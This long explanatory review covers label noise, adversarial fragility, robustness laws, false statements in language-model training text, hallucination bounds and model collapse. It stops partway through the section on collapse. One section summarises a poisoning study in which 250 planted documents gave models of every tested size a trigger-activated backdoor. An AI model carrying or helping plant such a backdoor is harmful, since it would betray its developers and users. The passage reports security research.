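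Other methods try to keep the wrong labels from influencing training at all. In co-teaching, two networks train side by side and each picks examples with a low loss for the other to learn from. This relies on mislabelled examples having a high loss early on, which was true on MNIST. Over the first ten passes, a randomly chosen mislabelled image had a higher average loss than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one at least 97.7% of the time, even with 80% wrong labels. Over 50 passes, the figure for 80% wrong labels dropped to 72.2%, because the network had begun to memorise the errors.

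Errors that follow a pattern weaken this assumption. Baygorrea and Gomes also trained networks on data in which 40% of the images of each digit carried the label of the next digit up. After one pass through the data, the network gave the recorded wrong label for 21% of the mislabelled images, compared with 0.8% when the same share of labels was wrong at random. It gave the next digit almost as often for correctly labelled images, so it was already learning the labelling mistake as a rule, though it had hardly begun to memorise individual errors.

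## How memorised errors make a network sensitive to small changes

A network that memorises wrong labels can still have a low error on unaltered test inputs, provided each wrong label affects only a tiny region of inputs. An attacker who can alter inputs slightly can cause many more errors, because far more inputs lie near these regions than inside them.

Suppose inputs are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the right label is always 0. A classifier has memorised 1,000 training examples, 50 of which have the wrong label 1, and it errs only within an interval 0.0001 wide around each of those 50. Its clean error is 50 × 0.0001, or 0.5%. But an attacker who can move an input by up to 0.01 in either direction can cause a wrong answer on about 63% of inputs. With 500 wrong labels among 10,000 examples, and intervals a tenth as wide, the clean error is still 0.5%, but the attacker succeeds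 on nearly every input.

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, call these regions "basins". They prove that if the overfitting is benign and every kind of input has some chance of a wrong label, the basins cover a negligible share of inputs as the data grow. Under these conditions, they also prove that with enough data every input has a basin within any chosen distance. This helps explain why a network that withstands random noise can still fail against an attack. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

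### A guarantee for every interpolating classifier

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, give a sufficient number of examples. Their theorem uses these symbols:

- μ is the distribution of inputs, C is a closed and bounded region that the analyst chooses, and μ(C) is the share of inputs that fall in C.
- ρ is the distance by which an attacker can move an input.
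- N, the covering number, is the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that together cover C.
- η is the probability that a training label is wrong, independently of the others.
- m is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails.

If

m ≥ (8N / (μ(C) η)) × ln(2N/δ),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial risk of at least μ(C)/4.

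For example, suppose 100 balls cover all the inputs, so that N = 100 and μ(C) = 1, and suppose η and δ are both 0.05. The first factor is 16,000 and the logarithm is about 8.3, so about 133,000 examples are enough for at least a quarter of inputs to have a wrong answer within distance ρ, however low the clean error is.

The proof, for two classes, goes as follows:

1. One of the two true classes contains at least half of the inputs in C. With high probability, at least mμ(C)/4 training examples come from that class, which is about 33,000 in the example.
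2. Cover this class with N balls and discard each ball that holds less than 1/(2N) of it. The discarded balls hold less than half of the class between them, so the others hold at least half.
3. Each training example from the class has a probability of at least η/(2N), here 0.00025, of landing in a particular remaining ball with a wrong label. With 33,000 examples, the ball receives about eight wrong labels on average, and the chance that it receives none is about 0.00025. The chance that any of up to 100 balls receives none is therefore at most 2.5%.
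4. Two points in the same ball are at most ρ apart. Every input of this class in a remaining ball is therefore within reach of a mislabelled example, where the classifier gives the memorised wrong answer. These inputs make up at least half of half of μ(C).

The theorem does not depend on the type of classifier or how it was trained. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues had already proved a similar result in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), but only for inputs that gather in dense balls, each containing a single class. Paleka and Sanyal removed both conditions.

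Choosing a smaller C can reduce the number of examples needed, but it also lowers the guaranteed adversarial risk. Suppose 20% of inputs form a cluster so tight that one ball covers it. If C is this cluster and η and δ stay the same, about 3,000 examples are enough, but the guaranteed adversarial risk is only 5%.

### Experiments with added noise

Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on a very simple task. They made 4,000 training examples, each by adding random noise to the pixels of one of two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. They then flipped some of the labels, trained a four-layer network and attacked it with changes of up to 64/255 per pixel.

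When the pixel noise was weak, all the examples of a digit were almost identical, and the network could not memorise the wrong labels. Its test error and its error under attack both stayed low. With strong pixel noise, the network could tell the examples apart and fitted every label. For some shares of wrong labels, its test error stayed close to 0 while its error under attack rose sharply. In this task, wrong labels therefore made the network fragile only when it memorised them.

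The network's internal values support this explanation. Sanyal and colleagues plotted the values just before the last layer and found that most successful adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples of the opposite class. After 20 training steps, the network separated the correctly labelled examples but had not yet fitted the wrong labels. Far fewer attacks succeeded at that point than after 160 steps, when the network had fitted all the wrong labels.

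Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to various shares of the training images in the full MNIST collection. The error under attack again rose much faster than the ordinary test error. They later repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10. From those results, Paleka and Sanyal read that an attacker caused an error rate of about 80% with changes of 0.004 per colour value when 10% of labels were noisy, and with changes of only 0.001 when 70% of labels were noisy. Colour values here run from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.004 is about one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

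Label noise is only one cause of adversarial examples. Sanyal and colleagues report that removing the wrong labels does not by itself make a network robust. They also point to ordinary training, which favours simple boundaries between classes that can pass close to many inputs. In one test, they trained a network on the 100 detailed classes of CIFAR-100 and then merged its predictions into broader classes. This network was more robust than one trained directly on the broader classes.

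### What the theorem leaves unexplained

The theorem's sample size is far too large to account for these experiments, in which the effect appears with 50,000 images. An MNIST image is a point in a cube with 784 dimensions. For changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that covering the cube would require about 10⁷⁸⁴ examples. An exact count gives 5⁷⁸⁴ balls, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, which is still far too many.

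Real images occupy only a small part of the cube, so a better choice of C would reduce the number. Paleka and Sanyal checked whether this could close the gap on CIFAR-10. If the images filled a space of k dimensions, the covering number would grow as (1/ρ)ᵏ, and an attacker with four times the reach would need only 1/4ᵏ as many wrong labels for the same effect. In the CIFAR-10 results, four times the reach made up for having one-seventh as many noisy labels, so k would be about 1.4, which is far too low for the number of ways photographs vary.

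A stronger theorem of the same generality cannot close the gap either. Paleka and Sanyal prove this with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, where the true label depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2. Their classifier is wrong only at the mislabelled training points. On a high-dimensional sphere, random points are almost all far apart, so very few new inputs fall within 1/4 of a training point. The adversarial risk tends to 0 as d grows, even with 1.01ᵈ training examples. For d = 3,072, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 19 trillion examples.

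A realistic network cannot be wrong only at isolated points, because its score changes continuously and each error spreads to nearby inputs. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that the wrong region around an error may be much wider in some directions than in others. In their illustration, the data lie on a line in a plane. Each wrong label affects only a very narrow stretch of the line, but the wrong region widens just above it, like the letter T. Inputs on the line under the top of the T are classified correctly, but a small upward shift changes their classification. A number of examples proportional to 1/η is then enough to make a large share of inputs vulnerable.

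Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that networks with one hidden layer behave similarly. The number of examples needed would then grow only as a power of the number of dimensions and hidden units, rather than exponentially with the dimension.

### Human mistakes, random noise and poisoning

The damage also depends on which examples have wrong labels. Suppose half of all inputs belong to 10 common kinds and the other half to 10,000 rare kinds, and an attacker can move an input anywhere within its kind but not into a different kind. Ten wrong labels would make half of all inputs vulnerable if there were one on each common kind, but only 0.05% if they were all on rare kinds.

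People may make most of their labelling mistakes on unusual examples. Paleka and Sanyal used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which three people had labelled each image and the majority label was used. About 9% of these labels were wrong in CIFAR-10 and about 40% in CIFAR-100. They trained networks to fit these labels exactly, and compared them with networks trained on the original labels and networks trained on labels with the same share of uniformly random errors.

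In both datasets, random errors made networks more vulnerable than human errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network that had memorised the human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels. The images that people mislabelled were also less typical of their class, judging by how much the loss on an image rises when that image is left out of training.

This is encouraging for photographs, but human errors do not always fall on rare examples. Larson and Leach found many wrong labels among scanned letters, a common kind of document. An experiment with random label flips can therefore overstate the danger from real errors in one dataset and understate it in another.

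A poisoner can do more damage than random label noise by spreading the wrong labels so that they reach as many inputs as possible. Paleka and Sanyal prove that random noise at the same rate achieves at least half the poisoner's adversarial risk if the attacker can move inputs twice as far and the training set is larger by roughly a logarithmic factor, which can be substantial. Suppose a poisoner makes 80% of inputs vulnerable with 500 wrong labels among 10,000 examples. To guarantee with 95% confidence that random noise makes at least 40% vulnerable, Paleka and Sanyal's formula requires about 230,000 examples, and so 23 times as many wrong labels.

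### The law of robustness

The size of the network matters for another measure of sensitivity, the Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a function with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions must have a Lipschitz constant of order at least

√(nd/p),

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise and on how closely the function fits it.

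Here, a network "fits" the training data if its mean squared error on that data is below the noise level, which is the error of the best possible prediction. If the labels are 1 or −1 and 5% of them are flipped at random, the best prediction is 0.9 or −0.9 and the noise level is 0.19. A network with a clearly lower training error has fitted some of the noise.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training examples with 3,072 dimensions each, so nd is about 154 million. If we ignore the other factors and scale distances so that a typical input has length 1, a network with 1.54 million parameters must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 10. A constant of 1 is possible only with about 154 million parameters or more. Merely fitting 50,000 labels typically takes about 50,000 parameters, so fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many.

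The proof relies on the fact that when the input dimension d is large, a smooth function takes nearly the same value at almost every input, so it is unlikely to match labels that vary at random. A single function with Lipschitz constant L matches all n labels with probability about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can produce roughly eᵖ distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives the law, which is that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

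Bubeck and Sellke also show that the law is nearly the best possible. A sum of smooth bumps, one centred on each training example, fits all the labels with n(d + 1) parameters and a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with the data.

The law has several conditions:

- The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, the property that makes smooth functions nearly constant in high dimensions. Bell-shaped clouds and evenly covered spheres have it, as do mixtures of a limited number of such distributions.
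- The weights must not be extremely large. Bubeck and Sellke construct networks with three layers and unlimited weights that break the law.
- The labels must contain noise. Without it, a smooth function might fit them all perfectly.

The law also gives only a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, so it allows a large network to be smooth but does not guarantee it. A high Lipschitz constant does not show that many inputs are vulnerable, because the function may be steep in only one place.

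### Extensions and tests of the law

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, relax the conditions to allow any distribution of inputs in a bounded space, but obtain the weaker limit √(n/p). They also prove a limit of order n^(1/d) that holds however many parameters the model has, because as examples fill a bounded space, some with different labels end up close together. In 10 dimensions, 1,024 times as much data doubles this limit. In 3,072 dimensions the limit hardly matters, since for 50,000 examples n^(1/d) is only about 1.004.

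*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the restriction on weights for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, up to a logarithmic factor. The limit is about √(n/m), where m is now the number of hidden units. This agrees with the original law because such a network has about md parameters. Each ReLU unit bends the function along a flat surface, and bends along different surfaces cannot cancel out, so a sharp bend makes the function steep somewhere. If the function has Lipschitz constant L, no bend can change its slope by more than 2L. A network that computes a smooth function can therefore always be rewritten with moderate weights, whatever its original weights were. Apart from the logarithmic factor, this settles a 2020 conjecture about such networks by Bubeck, Yuanzhi Li and Dheeraj Nagaraj.

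The Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure for classifiers, because multiplying all the scores by 100 multiplies the constant by 100 without changing any answer. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different answer. It proves that when a classifier's training error is below the unavoidable error, about n parameters allow only a small average distance, and a large one requires about nd parameters. In its experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances and higher test accuracy. The law permits this pattern, but it only sets a minimum size, so it cannot explain why training finds the more stable solutions.

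Comparisons with real datasets depend heavily on d. The images in a collection vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension of 15 to 150 for MNIST. By this estimate, a robust network would need about 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments with adversarial training, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, well above the 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. Bubeck and Sellke call this discussion "highly speculative".

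Wu and colleagues disagree about ImageNet, arguing that 10 to 100 million parameters can be enough to fit it robustly, in line with their weaker limit. The best ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison still misclassified about 38% of images under attack, but it is unclear whether the model's size limits its robustness.

The law concerns robustness on the training data, which can differ from robustness on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows why. If a function with Lipschitz constant L fits its training labels exactly, an attacker who moves the training inputs by ρ can raise the mean squared error to at most (Lρ)². With L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, that is 0.01. On new data with equally noisy labels, the error is at least the noise level, which was 0.19 in the earlier example. A function can therefore look robust on its training examples because it has memorised their errors.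 More and colleagues leave experiments to future work.

### Large models can still be fragile

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that extra parameters do not guarantee robustness. They study linear models with many more weights than examples, and find similar results for a simplified model of very wide networks. In the cases they consider, the overfitting is benign, meaning that the model fits noisy training data but still predicts well on ordinary inputs. Yet its mean squared error under adversarial attack rises without limit as the amount of training data grows, even though the true function is robust.

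Suppose, as a simplification, that each training example has a private feature, equal to 0.01 for that example and 0 for every other input, and that the true function ignores all these features. To fit a label error of 1, the model can give the example's private feature a weight of 100. This feature is 0 for ordinary new inputs, so their predictions do not change. But an attacker who raises it by 0.1 moves the output by 10. If the model has fitted 100 such errors, the attacker can change all 100 private features by 0.01 each. The Euclidean distance is still 0.1, but the output moves by 100.

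Without noise, the model has no errors to memorise, and Hao and Zhang show that its fit stays robust. They also show that in ridge regression, which penalises large weights, under further conditions no penalty strength makes both the ordinary error and the error under attack small. A weak penalty lets the model fit the noise, while a strong one also suppresses the true pattern.

### Leaving some labels unfitted

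All these results concern networks that fit at least some of the noise, so a developer can avoid them by stopping training earlier. Bubeck and Sellke suggest this and cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness. Distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one, does not avoid the law, because the limit then depends mainly on the small network's size.

Adversarial training also keeps a network from fitting some wrong labels. To give the same answer throughout a region around each example, the network has to avoid fitting a wrong label that sits among many right ones. Sanyal and colleagues found several mislabelled images in the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets. Ordinary networks fitted all of the wrong labels, while adversarially trained networks fitted none.

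Sanyal and colleagues also gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images. An ordinary network fitted every label. An adversarially trained network failed to fit 997 images, 994 of which had been given random labels. If they used all 60,000 training images, about 8,100 labels were wrong, since a random label is right a tenth of the time. The adversarially trained network would still have fitted about seven in eight of these wrong labels.

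Adversarial training lowers a network's accuracy on unaltered images, which may be partly because the network fails to learn rare examples. A rare but correctly labelled example can look just like a labelling mistake. An unusual dog, for instance, may resemble the cats in the training set more than the other dogs. Sanyal and colleagues found that the training images that adversarially trained networks got wrong were often of this kind, and that the networks also misclassified similar test images. As they strengthened the attacks used in training, the accuracy of one type of image classifier fell from 99.98% to 86.03% on training images and from 95.25% to 81.62% on test images.

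## False statements in the text that language models learn from

An image in a labelled dataset usually has one label, which is either right or wrong. Text has no such labels, and a language model learns from many documents that can answer the same question differently. The harm from false statements therefore depends on how they relate to one another as well as how many there are.

### Errors that disagree and errors that agree

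Suppose the training text answers a question correctly half the time. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over ten alternatives, each alternative makes up 5% of the answers. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50%, so a program that always picks the most probable answer is always right. If all the wrong answers are the same, the two answers tie at 50%, and the program picks the wrong one if it is even slightly more common.

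In this example, random errors do less harm only because they split the vote. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training also shifts probability towards correct answers. The measure was

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all possible wrong answers).

If each problem appears in the training text once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, a model that only reproduces the frequencies in that text is right 50% of the time, however many forms the errors can take.

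The training text contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each solved step by step, once correctly and once wrongly. In one version of the text, the errors were random, while in the other, a single false rule produced the errors for every problem of the same type. Krestnikov trained four models of each size from scratch on each version.

| Parameters | Correct share against random errors | Correct share against a consistent false rule |
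|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Only the largest model favoured the correct answer over random errors, and no model favoured it over the consistent rule. Small models also give probability to wrong answers that never occurred in training, so their low scores don't mean that they favoured falsehoods. On related problems with no errors in the training text, the correct answer got 99.7% of the probability in the largest model but only 64.1% in the smallest. The scores against the consistent rule were slightly below 50% because the false solutions were shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to have higher probabilities. For solutions of equal length, these scores were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

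The usual test compares the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time. On this test, the 86-million-parameter model favoured the correct answer in 87.4% of cases with random errors, but this figure greatly exaggerates the effect.

The model also favours consistent errors more often as they become more common. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, it favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs, and this rose to 90% of pairs when 80% of the solutions followed the rule. Random errors have much less effect, even when they are common. With four different errors for each correct solution, the largest model still gave the correct answer 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from frequencies alone.

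The result was similar for consistent errors in ordinary text. Krestnikov altered Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing each name with the same substitute throughout, such as "Japan" for "France", and trained models on an equal mix of original and altered text. The models favoured the original over the altered paragraph in only 46 to 49% of pairs.

### Explanations that Krestnikov withdrew

The first version of the paper attributed the results to compression. A correct rule takes little space to describe, whereas random errors have to be stored one by one. If training favours short descriptions, the correct answer should gain more as the false system gets more complicated. Two experiments seemed to confirm this, but neither result held under the stricter measure.

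One experiment used several false rules and picked one at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised the proportion of pairs in which the model favoured the correct solution from 47% to 79%. But the second rule only split the probability of the wrong answers, so the correct answer's share of the probability, measured against all the wrong answers together, hardly changed, going from 47.9% to 47.8%.

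The other experiment used a single false rule that added a number from a table with 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. In the largest model, the correct answer's share of the probability rose from 55.6% with one entry to 71.8% with 64 when the only alternative counted was the wrong answer in the training text. The share fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when every answer the table could have produced was counted. The model had not learned the longer tables, so it spread probability over wrong answers that the first measure left out.

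Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that more complicated falsehoods lose more probability. The paper also drops two other early claims: that consistent errors push the correct answer below chance and that the effect appears at every model size.

The table with one entry is an exception. It is a consistent false rule, yet the correct answer scored 55.6% against it in the largest model and 62.6% in the smallest. The rule makes only the first multiplication wrong and leaves the rest of the solution correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

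A further experiment, with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, suggests that the predictability of errors matters more than their complexity. The correct answer's share of the probability was measured against the same set of possible wrong answers in every version. This share was 54 to 57% when the wrong answer in the training text was random, but only 43 to 45% when the wrong answer depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, a pattern that a model can learn. The correct answer was still more probable than the particular wrong answer that the digit selected, so the model may have become less certain overall. All these models are far smaller than current commercial ones, and the controlled results come from mathematics.

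### False statements that occur together

False statements may also cluster in the same documents. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, looked for clusters in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had judged the events mentioned. Of about 71,000 mentions with a definite judgement, 2.09% were labelled "certain-false". If these were scattered independently, both mentions in a pair would have that label 0.044% of the time. In pairs from the same article, both had it 0.09% of the time, about twice as often.

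This is only indirect evidence about falsehoods. Such labels record whether a text presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not happen can also count as "certain-false".

If falsehoods do cluster, a model can lower its loss by working out early on what sort of document it is processing. An article that denies the Moon landings is more likely than most to make another false claim later. Ravfogel and colleagues studied this incentive with artificial examples, each made of two statements that link a subject to an attribute, such as a person to a nationality. In a proportion ρ of the examples both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. If there are many possible attributes, knowing which type of example it is reduces the average loss on the second attribute by

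−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

This is 1 bit when half the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

When 99% of its training examples were true, a one-layer transformer memorised the correct pairs within about 1,000 steps. At that stage it confidently predicted the correct second attribute even after a false first statement. Its internal values did not separate true first statements from false ones until about 7,500 steps. At roughly the same time, it became less confident about the second attribute after a false statement.

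The separation was linear, which means that a weighted sum of the internal values was enough to tell the two cases apart. In a simplified version of the network, it arises as follows:

1. The attention layer adds up contributions from the subject and from the stated attribute.
2. If the attribute matches the one the network has memorised, parts of these contributions cancel. If it doesn't match, they remain.
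3. Normalisation rescales the total to a fixed length. After a true statement there is less to share that length, so the prediction of the next attribute becomes stronger. After a false one, the leftover parts weaken it.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters trained on ordinary text. It gave the correct answer a probability about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. A linear classifier could use the values in Llama's middle and late layers to tell true statements from false ones with over 95% accuracy. Shifting the values in one layer towards the average for true statements tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. This behaviour fits the hypothesis but does not show that Llama's internal mechanism is the same, and Ravfogel and colleagues expect that other mechanisms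 exist.

In this account, "true" means consistent with what the training text most often says about a subject, so a falsehood that most documents repeat would count as true.

### A few hundred poisoned documents

Language models learn to adapt to context, so an attacker can try to plant a behaviour that appears only in one context. This is called a backdoor, and the phrase that activates it is the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents are needed to plant a backdoor. The study came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

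The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave larger models more text, as developers normally do, so the largest models received over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and repeated each combination with three random seeds. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise. This effect is harmless and easy to measure.

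The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. In smaller experiments on fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data.

A likely reason is that clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so adding more clean text does little to counteract the poisoned examples. In Krestnikov's experiments, by contrast, every false solution competed with a correct solution to the same problem, so the proportion of each mattered. Halder and colleagues found a different pattern for overall quality, which declines roughly as a power of the share of bad data.

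Souly and colleagues did not test whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. More complex behaviours might take more documents to implant, and models above 13 billion parameters might respond differently. The study also did not cover false facts, which can affect a model's behaviour well outside their subject.

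### Errors from error-free text

A model trained on text with no false statements can still produce false statements, which can later end up in other models' training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains these errors by comparing writing with a simpler task, judging whether an answer is valid.

Let V be the set of valid answers and E the set of plausible but wrong ones, with |V| and |E| their sizes. Any language model can serve as a judge that accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Test this judge on a mixture that is half valid answers from the training distribution and half wrong answers drawn evenly from E. If the judge is wrong on a share m of them, then

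model's error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the difference between the model's total probability for the accepted answers and the training distribution's. For the proof, a model counts as calibrated if δ is small.

Suppose the judge accepts a share a of the wrong answers. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so their total probability is at least a. Suppose the judge also rejects a share b of the valid answers. A calibrated model then gives all rejected answers a total probability of about b. If there are few valid answers, little of this probability can belong to them, because each rejected answer has at most 1/|E|. The model's error rate is therefore at least about a + b, which equals 2m.

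Ordinary pre-training tends to make δ small. If the accepted answers' total probability were too high or too low, rescaling their probabilities would lower the loss, so training should correct the error.

### The singleton rate

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by encountering them. A person's birthday is an example. Kalai and colleagues call a question a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once, not counting replies such as "I don't know". The singleton rate is

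sr = number of singletons / number of training examples.

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of these concern people whose birthday appears only once. If we treat each statement in turn as the newest, then in 200 of the 1,000 cases the person's birthday appears nowhere else in the data. The chance that the next statement concerns someone new is therefore about 20%. This way of estimating what is missing goes back to Alan Turing.

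If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, a model that names a date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong just after pre-training. They use the facts that appear once, which the model may well remember, to estimate how many facts are missing.

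The exact theorem is weaker for small datasets. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/k − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and k is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. If sr is 20% and δ is 0, the guaranteed error rate is about 18% for 100 million examples but only 7.7% for 1 million. The paper also describes a calibrated method whose error rate is close to the singleton rate, so the bound cannot be much higher in general.

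The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Each correct answer is random and independent of the others, so no pattern can reveal a missing fact.
- There is only one way to write each fact.
- The training data contain no errors, and users ask the same mix of questions as the data answer.
- The model is calibrated, as models usually are after pre-training but not necessarily after later training.

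Kalai and colleagues expect errors to become more common if the second or third assumption fails. The first assumption limits which facts the theorem covers. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala gave an earlier version of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). That version gives no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear repeatedly or on systematic facts such as sums.

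Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with very simple models that predict each item from the one before it, training each on 10,000 statements about films. As the singleton rate (the share of facts seen once) rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements the models generated rose from about 0 to about 50%. That is below the singleton rate, which the bound allows because calibration also worsened.

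The researchers then deliberately made some models less calibrated by giving extra weight to a small part of the training data. Repeating as little as 5% of the examples reduced false statements by up to 40%, without lowering accuracy. The training data in these experiments contained only true statements. With real text, a developer would have to check the examples before repeating them, since repetition also strengthens a consistent error.

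### Objections to the bound

The bound doesn't make errors inevitable for every system. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". It makes no errors, but it is not calibrated, because it says "I don't know" far more often than the training text does.

Das and Srivastava (2026) prove in *Innovation* that any model that produces statements outside its training data will very probably produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. The proof keeps the earlier paper's assumptions that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Collecting more data does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements. In this framework, a statement counts as true only if the source of the training data could have produced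 it, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, anything that Wikipedia doesn't contain is an error.

The assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true is unrealistic in science, where existing knowledge makes some guesses far better than others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a "frontier" of plausible candidates. Guesses from this frontier can produce new knowledge as well as errors. If 20% of the candidates a model proposes are true, it makes one discovery for every four errors. The researchers trained models to suggest chemical formulas and changes to DNA, and counted exact matches with results that came after the models' knowledge cut-off. Models whose training data contained more facts seen only once made more discoveries.

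Other theoretical results about errors address different questions. Every language model has been proved to err on infinitely many inputs, but *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and Tian, 2025) shows that such errors can still be extremely rare if the training data are good and plentiful enough. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes a setting in which an algorithm eventually stops making errors for any countable collection of possible languages. This does not contradict the singleton bound, because the algorithm only has to produce new valid strings and need not match how often they occur.

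The tests developers use can discourage models from answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for this answer, so a guess could only improve the score. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points and a right one earns 1, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

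## Errors passed from one model to the next through generated data

Language models add their own errors to those of human writers, and some of their output later becomes training data for other models. People publish generated text on the web, and it ends up in new training sets because, according to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), nobody can reliably tell it from human writing. Developers also create synthetic datasets because good human text is scarce. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, either from the teacher's text or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token.

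### Fitting a normal distribution to its own samples

Researchers call the decline of models trained on earlier models' output "model collapse". The simplest case uses a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ², which measures its spread. Each generation has two steps:

1. Draw n values from the current distribution.
2. Fit a new normal distribution to these values, and discard the old one.

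The maximum-likelihood fit is the one that makes the drawn values most probable. Its mean is the sample average, and its variance is the average squared distance of the values from that average. This variance tends to be too small. Measured from the true mean, the average squared distance would be σ² in expectation. But the sample average lies in the middle of the sample and misses the true mean by a squared distance of σ²/n in expectation, and measuring from it removes exactly that amount. The expected new variance is therefore

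σ² − σ²/n = σ² × (n − 1)/n.

With n = 100, each generation loses 1% of the variance on average. About 37% is left after 100 generations and 0.7% after 500.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias in the estimated variance but does not prevent collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the expected variance then stays constant, but the variance still shrinks to 0 with probability 1. For example, suppose each generation multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but one increase and one decrease together multiply the variance by 0.75. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, while a few runs with enormous variance keep the average constant. The number of generations before collapse is roughly proportional to n, so collapse is slow when samples are large.

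The loss of variance reduces the frequency of rare values most. If the variance has dropped to 37% of its original value and the mean has not moved, values more than one original standard deviation from the mean are about a third as common as before, and values more than three away are nearly 4,000 times rarer.

If a word is missing from one generation's sample, a model that copies the sample's word frequencies gives that word a probability of 0, so it never appears again. The table applies a formula by Suresh and colleagues to such a model.

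| Occurrences in the original text | Chance of surviving 1 generation | 10 generations | 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |

A reader of the generated text will not notice this loss, because every word in it is a real word. Finding the loss requires counting the words and comparing the counts with those from the original.

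### The 2024 *Nature* study

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested the idea on language models by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then gave the model each block of 64 tokens from the training set, had it generate the next 64, and used these continuations as the training set for the next model.

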